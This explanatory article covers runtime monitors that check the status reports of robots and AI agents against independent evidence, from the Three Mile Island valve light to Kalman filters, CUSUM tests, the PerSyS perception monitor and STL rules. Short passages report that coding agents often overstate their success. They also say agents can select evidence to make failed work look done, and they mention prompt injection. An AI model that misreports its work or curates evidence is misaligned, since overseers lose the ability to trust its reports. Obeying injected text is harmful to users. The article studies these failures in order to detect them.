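# Runtime monitors that check the status reports of AI systems and robots

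## What does a status monitor check, and why is the system's own report not enough?

A runtime monitor observes a running system and judges whether its reports or behaviour meet stated conditions. The monitors described here check status reports, in which a system describes its own state, its surroundings or the work it has completed. A status report can be a number (a vehicle's position), a label (a gripper's "part held") or a sentence (an AI agent's message that it has issued a refund). To check a report, the monitor needs evidence from a source other than the system that made it. Engineers learned this well before robots and AI agents came into use. One example is the status report on a single valve in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

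### The valve light at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of the second reactor at the Three Mile Island plant, near Middletown, Pennsylvania. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened on top of the pressurizer, the tank that regulates this pressure. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open. Instruments in the control room indicated that it was closed, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official summary, *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

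The light on the panel showed only that the electric power that opened the relief valve had gone off. The operators concluded that the valve had shut, but it was still open. Coolant escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until the crew closed a backup valve between it and the pressurizer. In the first 100 minutes the system lost about 32,000 gallons, over a third of its capacity. The core overheated and partly melted.

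The command, the report and the valve's actual state did not all agree that morning. The command switched off the power, which should have let the valve close. The report was the light, which the operators read as "valve shut". The actual state, meaning how things are whether or not anything measures them, was an open valve. The evidence of that state came from elsewhere in the plant. The drain pipe behind the valve reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building, and four minutes later a disc on the overfilled drain tank burst.

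The operators had explanations for the hot pipe. It had read around 198°F before the accident because the relief valve or another valve leaked slightly, and they expected it to stay hot for a while after the relief valve had opened. The reactor vessel had no instrument for its water level, so the staff wrongly took a high level in the pressurizer to mean that water covered the core. The pressurizer level was high, but it didn't show how much water was in the vessel.

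IChemE, the British professional body for chemical engineers, lists the missing position indicator among the accident's causes and says that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy". The NRC later required plants to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room.

The same confusion is easy to build into a robot. A stepper motor turns in small fixed steps, and a simple controller tracks the motor's position by counting the steps it has commanded. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, calls this count "a command history" because an overloaded motor can lose steps that the controller still counts. Similarly, an acknowledgement that a command succeeded does not prove that the intended physical result occurred. If a laboratory arm completes the motions of transferring a powder but the balance reading does not change, the arm may well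 have transferred nothing.

### What a runtime monitor does

Testing before release cannot establish whether a particular report will be true on a particular day, but other methods can supplement it. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, judge testing and simulation insufficient by themselves for autonomous robots. The methods they survey include a tool that generates runtime monitors for a rover from formal descriptions of the rover and the monitor.

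A monitor works from a trace, the time-ordered record of a run. A robot's trace contains sensor readings and messages. The trace of an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools) contains messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Some parts of a trace are better evidence than others. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of agent sessions, separates the plan and the report, which the agent wrote, from the log of tool calls it executed. Comparing the report with the plan alone would show only whether the two texts agree, not what happened.

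The monitor computes a score from the trace. When the report is a number, a natural choice is the residual, which is the difference between the reported value and an independent measurement of the same quantity. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alarm raised when the report was true or the situation was safe. A missed detection is a failure to raise an alarm when the report was false or the situation was dangerous.

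For a given score, moving the threshold to reduce false alarms usually means missing more faults, and vice versa. The drain pipe at Three Mile Island had two thresholds. Besides the 200°F sign, another procedure told operators to close the backup valve at 130°F. Because a small leak kept the pipe near 198°F, a monitor set to 130°F would have sounded almost constantly, and crews soon ignore such an alarm. A 200°F threshold was only about two degrees above the everyday reading. A threshold well above the leak's usual effect and well below 285°F would have worked better, but setting one requires knowing the pipe's normal temperature with that leak.

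What counts as normal also changes during a task. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot screwing a cap onto a vial. Resistance is expected while the cap tightens, but it may indicate a fault before the threads engage. A fixed torque limit will either interrupt normal tightening or miss an early fault, so the monitor has to track which phase the task has reached.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of a monitor. If one transfer in a hundred fails, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99 percent of the time but catches no failures. *Physical AI* recommends that evaluators count missed failures and false stops per operating hour, and measure the time from a detectable deviation to the protective response. This time matters because a correct alarm can still come too late to prevent damage, such as a broken vial.

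### Truthful and reasonable reports

A monitor can check whether a report is truthful and whether it is reasonable. A report is truthful if it matches the actual state, whatever the system intended. It is reasonable if it is compatible with physics, rules and context, which a monitor can check even when nothing measures the report's content directly.

The valve light's reading was plausible but false. The pressure had fallen to the point at which the valve was meant to close, the power was off, and valves of this kind normally shut under those conditions, so an informed person would have expected to read "valve shut". Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a laboratory sensor can also return a plausible number after a calibration fault. Finding such an error takes a second instrument or a reference weight, because the number will pass any check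 on the permitted range.

A true report can also look false. During the accident, the pressurizer level rose above its usual range while the pressure stayed low. Both readings were true, but the plant's superintendent of technical support had never seen the two diverge like that. A reasonableness check based on the plant's past behaviour would have flagged the readings as unusual. Flagging them for attention would have been right, but rejecting either as false would have been a mistake.

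Reasonableness tests are useful because direct measurement is often unavailable. Systems don't have a second sensor for every quantity, and no sensor can check some claims, such as that a document is now accurate. A reasonableness test can reject a vehicle position that would have required an impossible speed, without a second position measurement. When a report passes, the monitor has only failed to find a contradiction, which is weaker than confirming the report, and its output should distinguish the two.

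### Where false reports come from

The most familiar source of false status reports is a fault in a sensor or in software, such as a calibration that has drifted, a motor that has lost steps, or an indicator connected to the wrong signal. An outsider may also alter a measurement before the system reads it, or change the system's message on its way out. An attacker may need only text to manipulate an AI agent. Zhu and Cai describe prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page, a document or a tool's output redirects the agent that reads it.

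A system may also misdescribe its own work even when every instrument works and nobody interferes. This kind of error matters more as AI agents take over long tasks and summarise them in prose. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of 435 reports by coding agents. The most common type was overstated success, which includes false success, a claim that a task was completed when the actual state shows it was not. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examined runs in which agents left required files unread and concluded that the final report is not a reliable proxy for what the agent did.

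From the monitor's side these sources can look identical. It tests whether report and evidence match. A formula in *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting false completion reports, makes this plain. For a task *x*, one function scores what the run *τ* achieved and another scores what the final report *R* conveys to the user. The episode counts as unfaithful if

φ_exec(*x*, *τ*) < φ_report(*x*, *R*).

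In the simplest case both scores are 0 or 1, and the inequality holds when the work failed (0) and the report presents it as done (1). The inequality doesn't take motive into account. It can hold because the agent misread a tool's output, because it was trained to end its reports confidently, or because it set out to deceive. An investigator needs further evidence about how a false report came about before calling it a lie.

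When a system's report disagrees with an independent reading, either may be wrong. If a robot reports one position and an external camera gives another, the camera may have shifted on its mount. *Physical AI* notes that a robot finger that has stopped moving may have met an obstacle, reached a current limit, overheated or lost its communication link, and that only the surrounding readings, taken at the right moment, can distinguish these causes.

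A monitor sometimes lacks the evidence to check a status report. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that coding agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. They left 56 of these unresolved because the records were not enough to establish the relevant state of the work. They also note that a claim can go beyond its evidence and still be true. For example, an agent may say that a program works without having run it, and the program may work. A monitor therefore needs at least three verdicts: match, mismatch and not enough evidence. With only the first two, it would have to label claims it could not check as matches or mismatches, which would be misleading in either case.

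### What makes evidence independent

Independent evidence consists of measurements or records that the reporting component did not produce and cannot alter. Zhu and Cai include the same idea in their definition of "verifiable", which requires that success can be checked using evidence outside the model's own narrative. In practice, independence depends on what the report and the evidence share.

A separate sensor helps a monitor only if it measures what the status report describes. In a robot joint, an encoder (a device that measures the angle of a shaft) often sits on the motor, ahead of the gearbox. Friction, looseness and bending in the gearbox can leave the arm somewhere other than where the motor's angle implies. A second encoder on the motor shaft would miss this error too, but one on the output side of the gearbox can detect it. Neither encoder shows whether an object is slipping between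 the robot's fingers, so a monitor for "part held" needs touch, force or vision sensing instead.

Separate sensors can lose their benefit if one program filters both signals, because one bug can distort both. AI systems have a similar problem, since developers often ask a language model to check another model's work. Zhu and Cai argue that several copies of one model under different role names do not automatically supply independent evidence, because shared training data, prompts, tools and retrieval sources correlate their errors. A checking model that reads the same misleading context as the acting model is likely to make the same mistake. Similarly, tests that a coding agent writes for its own code can rest on the same wrong assumption as the code.

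Shared power supplies and clocks are easier to forget. If a sensor and its check use the same power supply, a drop in voltage can disturb both. If they use the same clock and it stops, an old reading can pass for a fresh one. A separate clock for the check can prevent this, but the two clocks will drift apart. *Physical AI* calculates that for a tool moving at half a metre per second, a timing error of 20 milliseconds produces an apparent displacement of one centimetre. Unless engineers synchronise the clocks or allow for the offset, the monitor will report a false mismatch.

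Each of these shared parts can lead to a common-cause failure, in which one fault corrupts both the report and the evidence used to check it. Independence is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the fault in question. Two cameras of different makes that share a power supply are independent with respect to a lens defect, but a blown fuse can disable both. The thermometer on the drain pipe at Three Mile Island was good evidence about the valve because it responded to escaping steam, not to the electrical signal that controlled the indicator light.

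The remaining condition is that the reporting component must not be able to change the evidence or choose which part of it the monitor sees. Zhu and Cai warn that an agent can change the object being evaluated, or select evidence that makes a wrong action look successful. They recommend fixing the objective, the action log, the identity of the environment and the origin of the measurements before the work begins, where possible. For physical equipment, they ask for append-only records, which let a system add entries but not edit past ones.

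This condition needs care when applied to an AI agent, because the agent's job is to change things. An agent that issues refunds must be able to cause a new entry in the payment system, but it must not be able to write that entry directly or edit it later. The payment system should create the entry itself once the money has moved, and the monitor should read it there rather than in the agent's summary.

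## How does a monitor compare a reported value with independent measurements?

A robot's reported position will almost never exactly match a sensor's measurement of it, even when both are working, so a monitor needs a rule for how much difference to accept. The monitor usually starts by obtaining a second value for the reported quantity from another sensor or a model. It then subtracts one value from the other to get the residual, divides the residual by the difference expected from ordinary measurement error, and compares the result with a threshold.

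### A worked example

Suppose a robot reports that it is 10.0 m from the end of a corridor, while a laser rangefinder at that end measures 11.2 m. The residual is −1.2 m. Whether that is a large difference depends on the accuracy of the two sources. Engineers express accuracy as a variance, the average of the squared errors. If the variance is 0.16 m² for the robot's position and 0.09 m² for the rangefinder, and the two errors are unrelated, the variances add up to 0.25 m². The square root of this, 0.5 m, is the standard deviation of the difference when nothing is wrong. The monitor squares the residual and divides by the variance:

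*q* = (10.0 − 11.2)² / 0.25 = 1.44 / 0.25 = 5.76

In other words, the two values lie 2.4 standard deviations apart. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) applies this score to teams of robots. For a single measured quantity and a well-calibrated model, the score approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared normal error. Standard tables give the threshold. When both sources work, *q* stays below 3.84 in 95 percent of checks and below 6.63 in 99 percent. A score of 5.76 therefore raises an alarm at the 95 percent threshold but not at the 99 percent one.

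Working instruments would produce a score of 5.76 or more in about 1.6 percent of checks. This figure alone does not give the probability that the robot's report is true, which also depends on how common faults are.

The choice of threshold matters more when the monitor checks often. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate produces about 360 false alarms an hour. The table shows the effect of three thresholds in this example. The last column is for the case where the robot's reports are off by 1.2 m, with the usual measurement error added.

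| Threshold on *q* | Difference needed for an alarm | False alarms per hour | Chance that one check catches a 1.2 m error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.84 (95%) | 0.98 m | 1,800 | 67% |
| 6.63 (99%) | 1.29 m | 360 | 43% |
| 10.83 (99.9%) | 1.65 m | 36 | 19% |

A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for repeated evidence. The multi-robot monitor labels a robot "suspect" only after a set number of consecutive triggers, and "fault" after a larger number. If the errors in successive checks were unrelated, three in a row would exceed the 99 percent threshold by chance about once in 28 hours. However, any three consecutive checks would all catch the 1.2 m error only 8 percent of the time, so the monitor would usually take longer to respond. In practice, successive errors are often related. For example, a shiny surface that disturbs a rangefinder will disturb many readings in a row. The real reduction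 in false alarms is therefore smaller than calculated here.

The same monitor stops declaring new faults and marks the data as temporarily uninformative when the uncertainty of its own estimate grows too large. This is a numerical version of the "not enough evidence" verdict.

A common-cause failure can put the same error in both the reported value and the independent measurement. The error then cancels when the monitor subtracts one from the other, so no threshold can reveal it. For example, if the robot and the rangefinder both use a map that is off by two metres, both positions are wrong by the same two metres and the difference between them doesn't change.

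### Where the second value comes from

The simplest arrangement is direct redundancy, in which several sensors measure the same quantity. It needs few assumptions about how the machine behaves, but duplicate sensors add cost. Ratasich, Platzer and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Fault Detection exploiting Redundancy with Uncertainties in Space and Time* (2019) that many machines already have sensors that measure related quantities. For example, an electric vehicle may have sensors on its battery, motor, transmission and wheels. A monitor can convert their readings of power, torque and rotation speed into estimates of the vehicle's speed and compare them.

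In analytical redundancy, the monitor compares the reported value with a model's prediction. If a robot was at 10.0 m a tenth of a second ago and is driving at 1 m/s, it should now be at 10.1 m. A reported position of 13 m contradicts the model even if no other sensor measures position. The model can also be wrong, because wheels slip and loads change, so the monitor has to track the prediction's uncertainty.

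The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, does this. It maintains an estimate of a quantity and a variance for that estimate, and it alternates between two steps. In the prediction step, the filter moves the estimate forward using a model of the motion and increases the variance to allow for what the model leaves out. In the update step, a measurement arrives and the filter moves the estimate part of the way towards it. For one directly measured quantity, that fraction is

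*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the variance of the prediction and *R* the variance of the measurement. With *P* = 0.16 and *R* = 0.09, *K* is 0.64, so the filter moves 64 percent of the way to the measurement. The variance of the new estimate is about 0.06, lower than that of either source.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, uses the difference between the measurement and the prediction, called the innovation, both to correct the estimate and to detect faults. The innovation's variance is *P* + *R*, again 0.25 here, so the monitor can apply the same chi-squared test as before.

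If a monitor's Kalman filter also takes in the values that the monitor is meant to check, a slowly growing error can pass each test and pull the estimate along with it. The next prediction then already contains part of the error, so the residual stays small. A monitor can avoid this by making its predictions from independent measurements only. Another option from the textbook is to have the filter estimate a sensor's constant error, or bias, as an additional unknown. This needs another source that reveals the bias, and the monitor should then watch the estimated bias, since a growing bias is a sign of a fault.

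Engineers can also train the model instead of writing its equations by hand. In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network in simulation to predict the next state of a robotic crane with a swinging load, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. At run time, the monitor divides each prediction error by the predicted standard deviation and averages the results over a short window. A second network estimates hidden properties of the crane, such as the strength of each motor, from its recent movements. The monitor raises an alarm if either the averaged error or these estimates move too far from their normal range.

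The team recorded 240 runs on a real crane with human operators. Eighty were normal, 40 included a blow to the load or cable, and 120 had one weakened motor. They scored the monitor by average precision, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of anomalies caught, across all alarm thresholds. A perfect monitor scores 1, and a random signal scored 0.17 on this data. AWARE scored 0.93 with high-quality motion tracking and 0.77 with cameras alone. With a conventional physics simulation of the crane as the predictor, the scores were 0.77 and 0.45. With cameras alone, AWARE also identified the weakened motor in 88 percent of cases.

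The camera-only result is more relevant to checking reports because the cameras need no access to the crane's own electronics. But Beddow and colleagues left out runs in which the cameras lost sight of the load or a marker, so their scores apply only when the cameras keep the load and markers in view. They also warn that a safe change in operating conditions, such as new terrain for a mobile robot, may cause false alarms.

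### Thresholds for real sensors

Many reports contain several numbers, such as the three coordinates of a drone. The monitor can combine the residuals into a single score that accounts for each variance and any correlation between the errors. The threshold then depends on how many numbers the report contains. *FusionCore* (2026), a filter for mobile robots, uses a 99.9 percent threshold of 10.83 for a compass heading, 16.27 for a three-part satellite position and 22.46 for a six-part position and orientation. In one test, a 500 m jump in the satellite position produced a score of 60,505, so the filter rejected the reading and left its estimate unchanged.

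Almost any threshold will catch a jump of that size. Choosing a threshold is harder for readings that are only slightly unusual, and designers sometimes depart from the tables on purpose. FusionCore applies a single threshold of 15.09 to all readings from the robot's motion sensor, even though some contain two numbers and others six. This makes the test more permissive for the shorter readings, so it will miss more small faults in them but is less likely to reject correct data during a violent manoeuvre.

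The tables are valid only if the errors follow a normal distribution and the engineers have estimated the variance correctly. If the true variance in the corridor example were 0.5 instead of 0.25, working instruments would exceed the 99 percent threshold about 7 percent of the time, or roughly 2,500 times an hour. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables* (2026) addresses a related problem on the sea floor, where environmental disturbances may be far from normally distributed or may persist from one reading to the next. For such cases, it recommends setting the threshold from recorded data rather than relying on the chi-squared table alone. This requires recordings that engineers can trust to be free of faults.

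Rejecting outliers also complicates the check on whether the variance is right. Engineers often average the score *q* over time. For one measured quantity, the average should be close to 1, and a lower average suggests that the assumed variance is too large. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that this reasoning fails once the filter has removed the largest residuals. With a 95 percent threshold and a correct variance, the remaining scores average about 0.76. An engineer who concludes from this that the variance is too large and reduces it will create false alarms. It is safer to compute the average before rejecting any readings, or to compare it with the lower value expected after rejection.

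### Small errors that last

A test that checks one reading at a time detects small errors poorly, even when they last a long time. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), a dataset of drone faults, cites earlier work that singles out two types of fault as difficult to detect. A stuck sensor keeps returning the same value, which can look correct while the drone hovers in place. A drifting sensor's readings move away from the true value so gradually that no single reading stands out.

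One way to detect such errors is to add up the scores *q* from a window of recent readings. According to the survey *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026), when there is no fault, the sum over *T* readings follows a chi-squared distribution with *T* degrees of freedom and averages *T*. For ten readings, the average is 10 and the 95 percent threshold is 18.3. A constant offset of one standard deviation raises the average to 20, so the sum exceeds the threshold more than half the time. A longer window can detect smaller offsets but takes longer to fill with faulty readings.

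Squaring the residuals discards their sign, although the sign is useful evidence. Random errors fall on both sides of zero, while a lasting offset pushes the residuals in one direction. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, makes use of this. Let *z* be the latest residual measured in standard deviations. After each reading, the monitor updates a running total *S*:

new *S* = max(0, old *S* + *z* − 0.5)

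The 0.5 allows for ordinary error, and the monitor raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit, for example 5. Without a fault, *z* averages zero, so *S* tends to fall by 0.5 per reading and keeps returning to zero. If an offset of one standard deviation appears, *S* rises by 0.5 per reading on average and reaches 5 after about ten readings. In the corridor example, the monitor would detect a lasting error of half a metre in about one second. A second total, with the sign of *z* reversed, detects errors in the other direction.

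The single-reading test at the 99 percent threshold would need about 17 readings on average to detect the same offset and would produce 360 false alarms an hour, compared with roughly 77 for the pair of cumulative sums. Raising the limit on the sums from 5 to 8 lengthens their delay to about 16 readings and cuts the false alarms to about four an hour. The delay grows roughly in proportion to the limit, while false alarms become rarer much faster, so a small additional delay can be worthwhile. Whether it is acceptable depends on how much damage an error can do before the monitor detects it.

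Abbas, Kumar and Chattopadhyay (2025), in *Quickest change detection for UAV-based sensing*, formalize the trade-off between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms. They measure the worst-case average detection delay and the average time until a false alarm. They study a single drone watching two separate places, and look for a rule that keeps the delay short while limiting false alarms and energy use. The drone collects no evidence about one place while it watches the other, so choosing where to look is part of the test.

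These calculations assume that successive errors are unrelated. A harmless error that persists, such as an error in wheel-measured distance caused by a slightly underinflated tyre, adds to the total just as a fault does. Performance on real machines can therefore be much worse. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) compared several methods for finding slight damage to a drone's propeller blades. When the researchers set the cumulative-sum test to detect 80 percent of the damage, its false-alarm rate was 55.1 percent. Their own method had a false-alarm rate of 20.4 percent at the same detection rate, which they consider acceptable where a missed fault is worse than a false alarm. The cumulative-sum test did much better on a second drone, whose chipped, bent and cut propellers caused stronger vibrations.

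### Detecting a fault and locating it

The residual in the corridor example has the same size whether the robot or the rangefinder is wrong, so it can't show which one is. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) distinguish fault detection, which establishes that something is wrong, from fault identification, which establishes what is wrong. If a comparison between a camera and a laser scanner fails, the monitor can conclude only that at least one of them is faulty or that the comparison itself gave a false alarm. If both sensors miss the same obstacle, the comparison may pass.

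Detecting a mismatch may be enough if the robot can stop, but a robot that has to keep going needs a correct value to use. A third source can show which value is wrong if at most one of the three is faulty. For example, if another sensor in the corridor reads 11.1 m, it agrees with the rangefinder to within 0.1 m and differs from the robot's report by 1.1 m, so the report is probably wrong.

Computer scientists worked out a general version of this rule in the 1960s, for machines with many processors that test one another. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, apply it to the software modules of a self-driving car. In the model, a working unit always judges the units it tests correctly, while a faulty unit may return any result. To locate up to *t* faulty units among *n*, the system needs

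*n* ≥ 2*t* + 1.

When *n* is only 2*t* and exactly half the units are faulty, the test results may not be enough to identify the faulty half. The working units pass one another and fail the faulty ones, and the faulty units can likewise pass one another and fail the working ones. The results then fit either half being faulty, with *t* faults in each case. With one more working unit, the working group has *t* + 1 units, which is too many for it to be the faulty group.

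Having enough units is necessary but not sufficient. At least *t* other units must also test each unit, and every sufficiently large group must test enough units outside itself. Consider five units in a ring, each of which tests only the next. The formula alone would allow two faults, since 5 = 2 × 2 + 1. Suppose unit 5 reports that unit 1 is faulty and all the other tests pass. Unit 1 may be the only faulty unit, or units 1 and 2 may both be faulty, since a faulty unit 1 can wrongly pass unit 2, and a faulty unit 2 can still correctly pass unit 3. The results fit both cases, so this ring can locate one fault but not two.

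### PerSyS: cross-checking a car's perception

Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2021), in a later paper also titled *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, turned this theory into a monitor called PerSyS. They tested it in simulation on Apollo Auto, Baidu's open-source driving software. In Apollo, separate modules list the obstacles found by a camera, a radar and a LIDAR (a laser scanner), and a fourth module merges the three lists. PerSyS compares the lists, and a test fails if one module lists an object that another should be able to detect but does not list. PerSyS rates the mismatch as high severity if the object is in the car's lane and low severity if it is elsewhere on the road.

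With four modules, the system can locate at most one fault, because locating two would require five modules. PerSyS also compares outputs over time, which gives it more tests. For example, a parked truck should not vanish between two scans, and a car cannot move further than its speed allows. With the modules' outputs from two consecutive moments linked in this way, the system could in theory locate two faults instead of one.

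The main experiment recreated a 2020 accident in Taiwan in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit an overturned truck. The researchers simulated clear daylight, night, rain and traffic, with ten runs of each, and placed the truck in the car's lane in half the runs. Apollo failed to detect the truck in 70 percent of the cases, which led to 14 collisions. The table gives the results for PerSyS, where "critical" means high severity.

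| Scenario | Correct critical | False critical | False non-critical | Average time from failure to impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 100% | 0% | 43% | 4.17 s |
| Night | 99.42% | 0.58% | 4.44% | 3.65 s |
| Rain | 91.53% | 8.47% | 49.55% | 4.04 s |
| Traffic | 94.96% | 5.04% | 67.67% | 4.11 s |

Antonante and colleagues conclude that PerSyS would have prevented nearly all the accidents by triggering an emergency stop. At its default speed of 25 miles an hour, the car travels about 45 metres in four seconds, which is normally enough distance to stop. In the rain, Apollo sometimes mistook patches of wet road for obstacles, and PerSyS would have stopped the car unnecessarily. Most of the low-severity false alarms came from camera errors about objects on pavements or in other lanes.

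The correct and false critical percentages add up to 100 in every row, so they appear to be the shares of critical alarms that were right and wrong. If so, they show how often a critical alarm was right, but not how many dangerous failures occurred without one. The experiment also used one kind of obstacle in one simulated street.

In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted the car's satellite position for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at a time. PerSyS compared this position with data from the motion sensor and with Apollo's own position estimate. It detected the fault every time but had trouble locating it. It never identified the faulty modules correctly using tests from a single moment, and did so 46.43 percent of the time using tests from two consecutive moments. The bad satellite readings had also corrupted Apollo's position estimate, so two of the three sources were wrong, but the tests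 could locate only one fault. The researchers suggest adding a source such as camera-based motion tracking, or making the position estimate robust to bad readings.

On randomly generated networks of 15 modules, designed so that up to five faults could be located, PerSyS identified every faulty module when there were five or fewer, as the theory predicted. With more than five, it still detected that something was wrong, but it identified the faulty modules less reliably as the number of faults grew. The calculation took less than 5 milliseconds for networks of up to 25 modules, which is fast enough for use in a car.

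Real tests are less reliable than the theory assumes, since a comparison can fail even when both modules are working. The 2022 follow-up by Antonante and colleagues therefore gives each test a probability of catching a fault and a probability of a false alarm, which the monitor can learn from data. The follow-up applies 18 tests to a newer version of Apollo. For each of six pairs of modules, the tests check for missed or falsely detected obstacles, positions more than 2.5 m apart, and different labels for the same object.

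The paper found one of its probability models effective in practice, but the model has a weakness when faults share a cause. It treats each fault as a separate chance for the test to raise an alarm. If a test catches each fault with a probability of 90 percent, the model gives a 99 percent chance of an alarm when both modules are wrong. But the paper notes that two classifiers trained on similar data can give the same wrong label, and comparing them then does not reveal the error.

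### Timing errors on a rover

Clocks that disagree can create a false mismatch, and so can a measurement that arrives late. For late measurements, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends storing a short history of estimates and applying each measurement to the estimate for the time the sensor took it.

Ratasich and colleagues built a monitor that makes timing part of the comparison, and tested it on a small rover that has to stop before hitting obstacles. The rover carried a LIDAR, a ring of sonar sensors and a depth camera. The monitor uses a database of how the rover's measurements relate to one another to find which available signals can provide the distance to the nearest obstacle. It found five ways to obtain this distance, and it can repeat the search when engineers add or remove a sensor.

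The monitor represents each reading as a distance range and a time range. It compares two readings only if their time ranges overlap, and treats them as consistent if their distance ranges also overlap. If the distance ranges do not overlap, it measures the gap between them. It flags the source with the largest total gap from the others as possibly faulty.

In the demonstration, an operator drove the rover towards a wall, and an obstacle appeared in front of it for a few seconds. The monitor raised several alarms, one from a stray sonar reading and the others from the sonar's timestamps, which were late when the obstacle appeared and too early when it disappeared. Even a correct distance could cause an alarm, because the monitor was comparing a measurement taken with the obstacle present to one taken without it. Whether this counts as a false alarm depends on what the report claims. The distance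 may have been right, but its timestamp was wrong, and a moving rover needs to know both how far away an obstacle is and when that distance was measured.

The allowance for delay may have contributed to these alarms. The researchers allowed 10 milliseconds for each of the eight sonar sensors, which they calculated from a maximum range of 3 m, the speed of sound and 1 millisecond for communication. Sound takes about 9 milliseconds to travel 3 m, but a sonar pulse has to reach the object and return, so the allowance was too short for distant objects. A longer allowance would reduce such alarms, but it would also let the monitor accept older readings as current.

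A monitor that uses the 2*t* + 1 rule should count only sources that can fail separately. The rule allows two faults among five outputs, but three of the rover's five ways to obtain the distance depended on the LIDAR, so a single LIDAR error would corrupt the majority and could make the two correct values look faulty.

Ratasich and colleagues also inserted faults into artificial data with three sources. The monitor correctly identified a source that was stuck at zero. But when one source's message arrived late, the monitor had only two values to compare and identified the wrong source as faulty. When it also kept the readings from the previous monitoring period, it could match the late message with the right moment and identify the faulty source.

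## How are checks on reports written as rules and run beside the system?

A residual compares two values of the same quantity, but when a robot arm reports "holding", there is usually no second value to compare. Engineers have to work out what else must be true if the report is true, for example that a load cell in the wrist soon registers the weight of the part. In runtime verification, they write this expectation as a rule in a formal language, and a program turns the rule into a monitor that checks whether the trace satisfies it.

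### Between testing and proof

*Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2025), a doctoral thesis based on work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), places runtime verification between testing and formal verification. Tests cover only the scenarios that engineers choose in advance. Formal verification proves that every possible run of a model satisfies a rule. This result is much stronger, but it applies to the model, and a proof about a gripper would need a model of the fingers, the friction and every part the arm might pick up. Runtime verification checks the same kind of rule on only the current run of the real system.

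The verdict therefore covers only that run. Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues (2024) describe limited coverage as a trade-off of the method in *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems*. A year without violations does not prove that the next grasp will succeed. A monitor also detects most violations only after they have begun, so something else has to limit the damage.

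Even simple rules about time produce awkward code when engineers program the checks by hand. Schirmer gives the example of a rule that a drone's altitude must rise over three consecutive readings within one second after a command to climb. The rule takes three lines in RTLola, a language for monitors. A handwritten version in pseudocode takes 42 lines, including a separate timer that runs in parallel with the main program and can easily fall out of sync with it. Schirmer describes the monitor generated from the RTLola rule as correct by construction because the translation from rule to code has a formal proof, though the proof does not cover mistakes in the rule itself.

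### A rule for a gripper

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about measurements that change over time. Suppose the lightest part that the arm handles weighs a little over 50 g. A suitable rule is that whenever the arm reports "holding", the load cell must read at least 50 g within 0.5 seconds. In STL this becomes

G( holding → F[0, 0.5]( load ≥ 50 ) )

G ("globally") means at every moment, the arrow means "if … then", and F[0, 0.5] ("finally") means at some moment in the next half second.

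A monitor can output true or false, but STL also defines a robustness score, the margin by which a trace satisfies or violates the rule. For "load ≥ 50", the score is the reading minus 50. F takes the highest score in its window, so if the load peaks at 63 g in the half second after the report, the score is +13, and if it peaks at 42 g, the score is −8. When the arm does not report "holding", the rule requires nothing and counts as satisfied. G takes the lowest score over all moments, so if the worst windows of three grasps peak at 63, 58 and 42 g, the whole run scores −8.

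The score is in grams, so its reliability depends on the accuracy of the load cell. If the cell is accurate to within 2 g, a peak reading of 51 g gives a score between −1 and +3, so the rule may have been met or broken. *Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals* (2021) extends monitoring to such cases by calculating with intervals instead of single values.

Small changes in the wording of a rule have large effects. Because of the G, this rule applies for as long as the arm reports "holding". If the part falls after three seconds and the report does not change, the load stays low for the next half second and the trace violates the rule. A rule that applied only at the start of the grasp would miss the fall. However, one reading of 50 g in each window is enough to satisfy the rule, so an electrical spike can hide an empty gripper. A stricter version requires the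 load to reach 50 g within half a second and then stay there for 0.2 seconds:

G( holding → F[0, 0.5] G[0, 0.2]( load ≥ 50 ) )

With a single spike of 63 g among readings of 10 g, the original rule gives +13 and the stricter one −40.

### Verdicts that have to wait

When the arm first reports "holding", the readings needed to check the report do not exist yet. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) describes monitors that return "unknown" in this situation, rather than true or false. If the readings keep arriving, the gripper rule always reaches a verdict after half a second, so this "unknown" is temporary, unlike a lack of evidence that waiting cannot fix.

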